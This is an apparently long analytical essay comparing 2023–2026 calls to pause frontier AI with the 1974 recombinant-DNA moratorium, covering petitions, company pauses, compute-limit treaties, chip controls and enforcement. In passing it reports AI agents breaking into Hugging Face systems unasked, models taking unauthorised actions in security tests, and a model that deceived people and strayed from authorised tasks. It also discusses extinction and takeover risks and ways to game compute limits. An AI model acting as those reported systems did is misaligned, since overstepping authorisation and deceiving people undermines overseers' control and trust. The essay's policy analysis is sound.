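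In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from the extra time. He compared studying the dangers in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair objection to that pause, but it is also the kind of objection Szilard complained about in 1935, because by the time a danger is advanced enough to study, developers have more to lose by waiting.

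### A prohibition, 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported its development. They named no addressee, but only governments could impose such a prohibition, so they were in effect addressing governments. In its press release, the institute complained that companies were pursuing dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

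At least 71,390 people have signed. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named among the signers the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023. Again, nobody seems to have counted the signers who worked for frontier developers.

This statement does worse on the test than the 2023 letter because it does not identify an act a developer could refrain from. A company that trains a somewhat better model every few months can always say that the latest one is not superintelligence. The conditions for lifting the ban are as vague as the "broad societal consensus" of the 2015 meeting on edited embryos. No developer is known to have cancelled or postponed anything because of the statement.

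### Signers with nothing to stop

The obvious objection to both documents is that most signatories, such as Prince Harry, were not going to train a large language model, so they gave up nothing by signing. The Berg letter showed biologists that their most likely rivals would wait too, but the 2023 and 2025 lists of signatories gave a developer almost no information about what its competitors would do.

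Defenders of these statements can reply that they were never meant as promises. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the 2025 statement was meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. That makes it a petition, and people don't normally judge a petition by whether its signers could do what they want banned; most people who campaigned against nuclear testing, for example, had no nuclear weapons.

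The reply is convincing for the 2025 statement but only partly so for the 2023 letter, whose signers asked the laboratories to act first and governments to step in only if they did not. But a petition should also produce results. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that, in the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the 2025 statement and only 5% supported the status quo. By early December 2026, no country was known to have prohibited superintelligence, and the main bills in the US Congress to regulate frontier AI had not become law. Laws can take years to pass, so this is not yet a failure.

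Scientists are still petitioning governments. The signers of an October 2026 open letter want an international AI regulator and want AI security breaches made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

### The employees' statement of July 2026

The people missing from the earlier lists signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed at its launch in late July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

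They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". This was a request for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, but ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow it.

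In 1974 Berg redrafted his letter to get the signatures of Cohen and Boyer, the people most likely to go ahead with the experiments. The July statement had the signatures of their counterparts in AI from the start, but it contained no request that they do anything.

The signers said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". That explains why nobody promised to stop regardless of what others did, but the signers could still have promised to put off a particular kind of training if their rivals did the same. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, came closest to such a promise when he wrote in his comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

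Most of the signers also had less power than Berg. He ran a laboratory and could decide which experiments it would not do, whereas an engineer at OpenAI can't call off a training run. Perhaps a few dozen of the 1,171 had that kind of authority, and they answered to boards and investors.

| | Open letter, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Employees' statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it name a clear act to stop? | Mostly | No | No |
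| Could signers have done the work? | Very few | Few, as far as anyone knows | Yes, as part of a company |
| Did developers hold back? | Google did not | None known | Two paused some training |
| Was the statement the reason? | No | No | Probably not the main one |

The two pauses in the last column came within weeks of the statement. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

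Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security standards before returning to its previous work. But Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping."

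Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the July statement. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether this was a success story and hoped that next time the companies would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events." The incidents are a better explanation, since both companies were responding to them, though the statement may have made a pause easier to announce. Two leading rivals were briefly holding back some training at the same time, but neither had promised the other anything and each could restart when it liked.

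### Offers with conditions

Companies have become more willing to talk about slowing down together. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). For a pause to hold, the company said, the leading laboratories would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down, and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules.

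Offers like these are not enough to produce a pause. If two rival companies each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep developing AI without breaking their promises. Somebody has to propose a specific action and a date for it, and then check that everyone is complying.

Amodei's September essay moved part of the way towards this. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Amodei left common limits on the pace of progress to agreements among companies and then among governments, and warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

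Later that month the White House brokered an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. More importantly, unlike the scientists in 1974, the companies did not agree to defer anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

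Companies can also withdraw a promise they made alone. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed it to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company has removed its pledge to halt development if it can't control the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he does not say what evidence would persuade the company of this.

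OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is the closest thing to a shared promise with a measurable limit. Pachocki suggested "common limits" that each developer would commit not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first long stage of training. A loss limit would be far easier to apply than a ban on "superintelligence", because a developer can measure loss in its own training run.

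Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures. But he pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models much more capable while staying within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought such limits would be good but easy to game. They gave the example of a model built never to use the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

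On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, endorsing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and what a developer would have to do to pass it. So far the companies are discussing what a promise might contain, as Berg's group did in April 1974, about three months before it published one.

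### Holding back a model, or a training run

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether an AI pursues the goals its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

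This was real restraint, and it presumably cost OpenAI money. But it differs from a shared pause in three important ways.

- **The model already existed.** OpenAI decided not to release it, whereas the signers in 1974 asked people not to make the molecules at all. An unreleased model can still be stolen or misbehave inside the company, as the July incident showed.
- **Nobody else had to wait.** Rivals could train and release whatever they liked, and they gained if OpenAI fell behind.
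- **OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision.** The headline of Jasper Jackson's article in the newsletter Transformer called scrapping the model a good call but added that "OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it."

The decision also did little to slow the overall pace of AI development. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Withdrawing a faulty version and shipping a better one two months later is quality control. The closest parallel is Berg's 1971 decision not to put his hybrid DNA into bacteria, which bound only his own laboratory.

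Anthropic's latest delay is more like the 1974 pause, because it applies to making a model rather than releasing one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay runs from November to January and no incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

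Outsiders were less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about a twentieth of its nominal length, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the later training run can start with better methods.

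Another of Anthropic's experiments, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, does better in Lifland's model. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. He would prefer an immediate pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

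Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example on safety, encourages its rivals to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says that a leading company can do more to raise its competitors' standards. Both effects are plausible, and a few weeks' delay by one company doesn't show which is larger.

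### Staying or leaving

Employees who think the work is too dangerous can quit. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. The difference this time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, was that key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Evan Hubinger, one of its senior safety researchers, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

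A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urged others to follow, writing that anyone who truly puts safety first should now leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He also admitted that for years he had played down the dangers so he could keep doing work he loved. Pollack suspected he would have done much the same in 1971 if his own work had needed gene splicing.

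Bengio acknowledged that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. He has an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to hire such employees.

Resigning is good evidence of sincerity because the person gives up a job. It can also change the public debate. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk after Coxon's announcement, which grew as chief executives called for a slowdown. Whether he influenced the executives is less clear. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: the accelerating pace of AI research and the Hugging Face incident.

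Departures might put pressure on companies in another way. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in the practice. If so, companies should also notice when people leave or refuse to join over safety. The effect would be strongest if the people leaving were hard to replace and all named the same practice.

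The drawback is that someone who leaves is no longer a practitioner. Coxon can't object to the next training run from inside, and his replacement may be less worried than he was. If only the most cautious people leave, the remaining staff will be less likely to support a pause. The scientists who signed Berg's letter all stayed in biology, and their promise mattered because they could have broken it.

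In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explains that he is moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, because competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Amodei named METR as an example of the kind of evaluator he wants inside every frontier company. People like Benton could therefore help provide an outside check on whether a laboratory is keeping its word, which the biologists of 1974 never had.

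A few well-publicised resignations probably help the case for restraint, but a steady loss of cautious staff would weaken it inside the companies. Employees could also stay and jointly refuse a particular piece of work until rival companies' staff refuse it too, which none of these people did. Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues had instead accepted that the race was happening and decided to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

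## Would a superintelligence pause have the other conditions that helped in 1974?

Suppose the heads of the frontier developers went further than the signers of July 2026 and promised one another to stop working towards superintelligence. Like the Berg letter, the promise would be signed by the people most likely to go ahead with the work. Whether they kept it would depend on how many of them there were, what they gave up by waiting, how long they had to wait and who backed them. Of these, only the number of developers clearly favours a pause.

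### Few developers, with a great deal to lose

There is no official list of frontier AI developers, but a strict count gives three and a generous one perhaps ten. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI are competing with them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind. In mid-1974, probably ten to thirty laboratories were able to do Type 1 or Type 2 experiments, so the AI field is smaller by this measure.

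But each developer is far bigger than a biology laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimates that the top companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers. Six developers had credited a total of 2,708 people on a recent model, and the estimate is higher because Anthropic and xAI do not publish such lists. Far fewer researchers are essential. David Luan, who headed an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a frontier model.

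A professor in 1974 could have made a forbidden plasmid with one student's help. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips and a large staff, and any employee might talk, as people eventually did about the insulin clones of 1977. So a developer would find it harder than a biologist to break a pause in secret, but would also have much more reason to try.

The nearest thing to a commercial stake in recombinant DNA in 1974 was a patent application that Stanford considered dropping. Anthropic has far more at stake. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives figures from a securities filing of 2 November. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.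 That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company must be counting on much more growth. It could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but it presumably signed those contracts expecting to sell newer ones.

Berg told Grace that people lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research because of the prospect of commercial products, and that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before companies get involved. In AI, companies got involved years ago.

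The leaders also have to worry that rivals would overtake them if they paused. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) calls this a collective action problem, in which "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does." Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

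Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri uses this figure, which is now old, to argue that if a lead disappears within months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to get one. That is a good argument against racing, but a company thinking of pausing alone will conclude from the same figure that its own lead would not survive the pause.

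The followers might slow down too, because some of them learn from the leaders. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. An unnamed American official said the US government considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese developers would have less to copy once the Americans stopped, though they could still catch up with the models that already existed.

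Open-weight models are a separate difficulty. Some developers, including the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable chips can then run the model or train it further, and nobody can recall the weights. Cohen's plasmid was also hard to recall, because it gave each recipient an unlimited supply, but Cohen asked recipients not to pass it on.

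### Chips as a control point

AI developers do depend on specialised chips to train frontier models, and these chips are much easier to control than plasmids. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, count only dozens of highly advanced chip factories in the world.

| | Cohen's plasmid | Boyer's enzyme | AI chips |
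|---|---|---|---|
| Could a user make more? | Yes, it copied itself | Yes, with the right bacteria and some patience | Only with an advanced chip factory |
| Could a user hide it? | Easily, in a refrigerator | Easily | A few chips, yes; thousands need a large building and a lot of power |
| What ended control, or might end it? | Other carriers, from October 1974 | A written method for purifying it | Better training methods, hidden stockpiles, new factories |

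Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take, measured in FLOP. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building.

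The draft sets so small a number to make cheating slow for anyone who stays below the inspectors' notice. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach the 10^24 limit, or about four years at a more realistic half speed. A cheat could go faster by linking many small groups of chips, but the draft bans research into ways of doing that.

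Barnett and colleagues graded 35 tools for halting AI by how ready they are. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or spotting new chip factories. But they gave chips that report their own location or refuse a forbidden job the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype exists. For now, inspectors would have to work on site, because a satellite can find a data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running a finished one for customers. Inspectors could make training harder by fitting slow cables between the chips, since training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025.

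The inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies and governments already own. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow a hundredfold by 2030, so this gets harder every year. They describe a simpler alternative in which chipmakers stop making new chips. Rival countries could easily check that a few dozen enormous factories were idle, without having to work out what any particular chip was doing. Stopping production would be extremely expensive, however, and would leave existing chips in use.

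Better training methods are the main long-term threat to any of these controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so a developer could then train a model that takes 10^26 operations today without exceeding the 10^24 limit. A single discovery can reduce the computing needed by much more than a year's progress does. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold. The estimate dates from 2024, and automated AI research, which the signers of July 2026 thought might be close, would probably speed up the decline.

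Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel keep lowering the limit. But the limit can't keep falling forever, because it would eventually reach home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

They therefore want to ban the research itself, both on better ways of training general-purpose AI and on more efficient chips. They admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, and the history of encryption supports this. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the United States restricted exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s. Determined users got it anyway, and some evidence suggests that American software companies lost business to foreign ones. Vermeer concludes that governments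 find knowledge and software far harder to control than physical things. Cohen similarly lost his control over gene splicing once other scientists had published their own carriers.

### Where would the line go?

A biologist could avoid Type 1 and Type 2 experiments and still have a career. He could clone frog or fruit fly genes without ever needing to put a tumour virus into a plasmid. Superintelligence is different because developers expect to reach it by making general-purpose models better at everything. A company that only wants a more reliable programming assistant may train a model that is also better at planning, persuading and doing AI research, so the company would have no obvious point at which to stop.

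In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't test for that without risking the catastrophe they were trying to prevent, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. So the draft uses the amount of computing as a substitute, and any unauthorised training run above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

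Al Ramiah and colleagues also prefer a limit on computing to a limit on abilities, because testing a finished model reveals only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. They would use tests to adjust the computing limit, lowering it when a developer matched an earlier model's performance with less computing.

This kind of limit is clear but crude, because it stops harmless large models and misses a dangerous small one. The 1974 limit was also crude. It ruled out some harmless plasmids and left biologists free to give *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, an experiment that frightened Curtiss. But the signers restricted only a few experiments at the edge of the field, while the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is below what several developers had already used by 2025. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much as the limit. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it this low because the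 same amount of computing will produce a more capable model in later years. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they would have to end most of their current work on new ones.

The draft exempts work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, provided that it does not advance general abilities. That condition would cause many disputes, because developers often sell one general model to programmers, doctors and scientists, all of whom would like it to reason better. A technical body would rule on doubtful cases, which is an improvement on 1974, when each biologist judged his own experiments, but there would be far more cases to decide.

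### Waiting for a consensus

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has no end date, only a vague condition about scientific consensus and public support. Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions: a mature field of alignment research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think meeting these conditions could take decades.

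The simple model used earlier for laboratories illustrates this. Suppose six developers each have a 0.1% chance of breaking the pause in any month. The table compares them with 20 biology laboratories under the same assumption.

| Who is waiting | For how long | Chance of no breach |
|---|---|---|
| 20 laboratories | 7 months | 87% |
| 6 developers | 6 months | 96% |
| 6 developers | 3 years | 81% |
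| 6 developers | 10 years | 49% |
| 6 developers | 20 years | 24% |

Having few developers helps for a while. Six developers could pause for nearly two years before the risk that one of them had cheated reached that of 20 laboratories over seven months. After ten years, the chance that at least one developer had cheated would be about 50%. For a 95% chance that none cheats in ten years, each developer's monthly chance of cheating would have to be about 0.007%, one-fourteenth of the figure in the table.

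These numbers are only illustrations, as they were for biologists, and the real chance of cheating would probably change over time. In the winter of 1974, a biologist tempted to cheat had less to gain each week because the conference was approaching. In a pause with no end date, a developer that cheated in the third year would have no reason to expect its rivals to resume work soon. Cheating would also become cheaper as training methods improved. But six companies under inspection might be much less likely to cheat than in the model, and they might all come to share the fear behind the pause.

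One breach could also do far more harm than in 1974, when Berg's committee thought the experiments were probably harmless. Those who want to ban superintelligence believe the first one could kill everybody. Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is widely considered a success even though four more countries have acquired them, whereas a treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure.

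However, breaching the computing limit would not in itself be a catastrophe. With present methods, a developer that used ten times the permitted amount would probably produce a model no more capable than those already on sale. The other developers would have some time to find out and respond. This is the best argument for setting the limit well below the dangerous level, though doing so is expensive, and it weakens as training becomes more efficient.

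A short pause with a fixed review would be much easier to keep. Developers could hold on to their staff and customers for six months, and each would know when the others might start again. Amodei objected that the pause proposed in 2023 would settle too little, and Scher and colleagues say that even five years might not be enough, though they accept that five years could reduce the risk substantially. Some people hope to need less time by having AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at it and more capable ones may not be trustworthy.

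The biologists' experience supports the objection. Their pause produced hardly any data on the hazards, and they went back to work because they had thought of a way to contain the bacteria. They could use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, which were still useful for copying genes. Superintelligence developers have no method as convenient, because a model too weak to be dangerous may not be worth much to them.

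Much would also depend on what happened if the review reached no agreement. If the pause then lapsed, a developer that disliked it could simply wait for it to end. If it continued, the pause would be open-ended despite the reviews. Under MIRI's draft treaty, it would continue. A conference would meet every three years, but the treaty has no expiry date, and the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen it. In 1975, the decision was made at a meeting full of people who wanted to resume their experiments.

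Even so, a short pause might be worth having as a rehearsal. Six months might show whether inspectors can tell what a data centre is doing and whether rival companies believe them, though it would not show anyone how to make superintelligence safe. If inspection fails during those six months, nobody should count on it for a ten-year pause.

### Governments in the place of the NIH

American funders helped most in 1974 by making it easy for scientists to wait. An AI company that pauses, however, has to justify the pause to investors who paid for data centres and expect a return. Some of these investors may also fear extinction, but each can expect another company to build superintelligence anyway.

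Grace found that firms followed the NIH's guidelines more rigorously than most academic laboratories did, partly because they had more money to spend on safety. But firms could follow those guidelines and still sell insulin, whereas a ban on superintelligence would forbid the product that several developers say they exist to make.

Governments would therefore have to do more than the NIH, which enforced its rules by attaching conditions to grants. They pay for little superintelligence research, so they would need laws, and a treaty to reassure each government that the others had passed and enforced them.

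MIRI's draft shows how far some people think this would have to go. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any monitored training run in writing before it started. Each member would set penalties for forbidden research, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or there was no time for them, members could sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres. These measures would also apply to countries that had never signed. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large stocks of chips first.

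Scher and colleagues call force a last resort and say that any member using it must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone. As precedents they cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, both of which targeted a much weaker country. An attack on China or the United States would be far more dangerous, and the draft is weakest in dealing with those two countries. A surprise inspection would need the consent of a council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies, and on the threat of an attack that could start a war.

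Its authors discuss several other objections:

- **It would help authoritarian governments.** Officials would be tracking chips and interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues accept the danger but think the present course is worse, since perhaps one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence.
- **A cheat could move too quickly.** Because the treaty leaves existing chips in place, a country that broke out could start training almost at once. Destroying the chips would give everyone else perhaps ten years' warning. Scher and colleagues decided that the benefits of keeping them were worth the risk.
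- **Governments don't want it.** They agree. When they wrote, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and shared information about data centres.

The last of these is the most serious for now. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China too needs to become "properly scared". American leaders have often treated restraint as an advantage for China. Abiri quotes Vice President Vance warning in 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

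Others doubt the danger itself. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, cites a long record of failed predictions of doom, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that humanity might well be extinct by the end of the twentieth century. He could fairly add the 1974 scare over recombinant DNA. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it can't show that extinction never happens, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of it.

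In the United States, Congress has only reached the proposal stage. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations of frontier models | No binding federal safety standards |
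| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Aimed at release, after the model exists |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start; one Republican backer |

Only the last is close to a pause. A regulator that could limit capability growth could hold every American developer to the same pace, which no company can do to its rivals. That would resemble the MRC's ban of July 1974 more than the NIH's caution. It would not bind anyone in China, and 18 months is a long time in a field where the leading companies are a few months apart.

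### The argument over Asilomar

Someone quoted by Michigan Public (2025) calls the Asilomar conference a "mythical sort of event", which people invoke for all sorts of purposes. Writers on AI invoke it often. Rogers (2023), in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, treats the Berg letter and the 2023 call for a pause as the only two of their kind in the history of science. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws lessons from the biologists for regulating AI. The two letters look similar, but few of the 2023 signers could have trained the models they wanted stopped.

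A commentary in Fortune (2024) argues that scientists should design the limits on AI, as they did at Asilomar, because they understand their creations best. The writer distrusts governments and businesses because they might misuse the technology. But the scientists who know most about frontier AI work for those businesses. Berg and his colleagues were university professors, and their employers did not depend on the paused experiments for income.

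Scher and colleagues cite the conference as evidence that scientists may accept bans on research when they fear they can't contain the results. The conference does support that claim, but the bans accepted there were much narrower than the ones Scher and colleagues propose. The participants deferred a handful of experiments and resumed nearly all their other research.

The critics mostly object to who took part. Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, points out that the researchers who would have to obey the rules also set the agenda. He quotes Senator Kennedy, who complained in 1975 that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, make a similar case against the Asilomar AI principles, which the Future of Life Institute produced after a 2017 meeting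 at the same place. They think this approach keeps the public out and leaves industry in control.

This is a strong objection to letting AI companies write their own rules, but we can't infer from it whether developers would keep a pause. The scientists of 1974 consulted almost nobody, and nearly all of them seem to have complied. A pause the public helped shape would have more authority and might last longer, though agreeing on it would take more time.

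Quartz points to a more practical difference, which is that a few powerful companies drive the technology and tend to be secretive. OpenAI would not explain how it trained GPT-4, partly because of competition. The biologists of 1974, who needed to publish, knew far more about their rivals' work than AI companies do.

Berg doubted that the method would work again. In a 2008 essay, which InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes, he wrote that a conference seeking consensus among very contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". Views on superintelligence are contentious, since AI researchers disagree about whether anyone should want it at all. The people at Asilomar disagreed about how large the risks were, but they broadly agreed about what the experiments were for.

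Nuclear technology may be a closer historical match for frontier AI than gene splicing. Vermeer compares AI with four earlier technologies and asks, among other things, how hard it was to start developing each one and whether it depended on physical things that somebody could control. AI that needs huge resources and trackable equipment would suit an international system like the one for nuclear technology. AI that is dangerous but within many people's reach would be more like genetic engineering. On those tests, frontier AI in 2026 is closer to the nuclear case, since a developer needs billions of dollars and buildings full of chips. As training gets cheaper, AI will become more like gene splicing, and governments that wait until then will no longer be able to control it through the chips.
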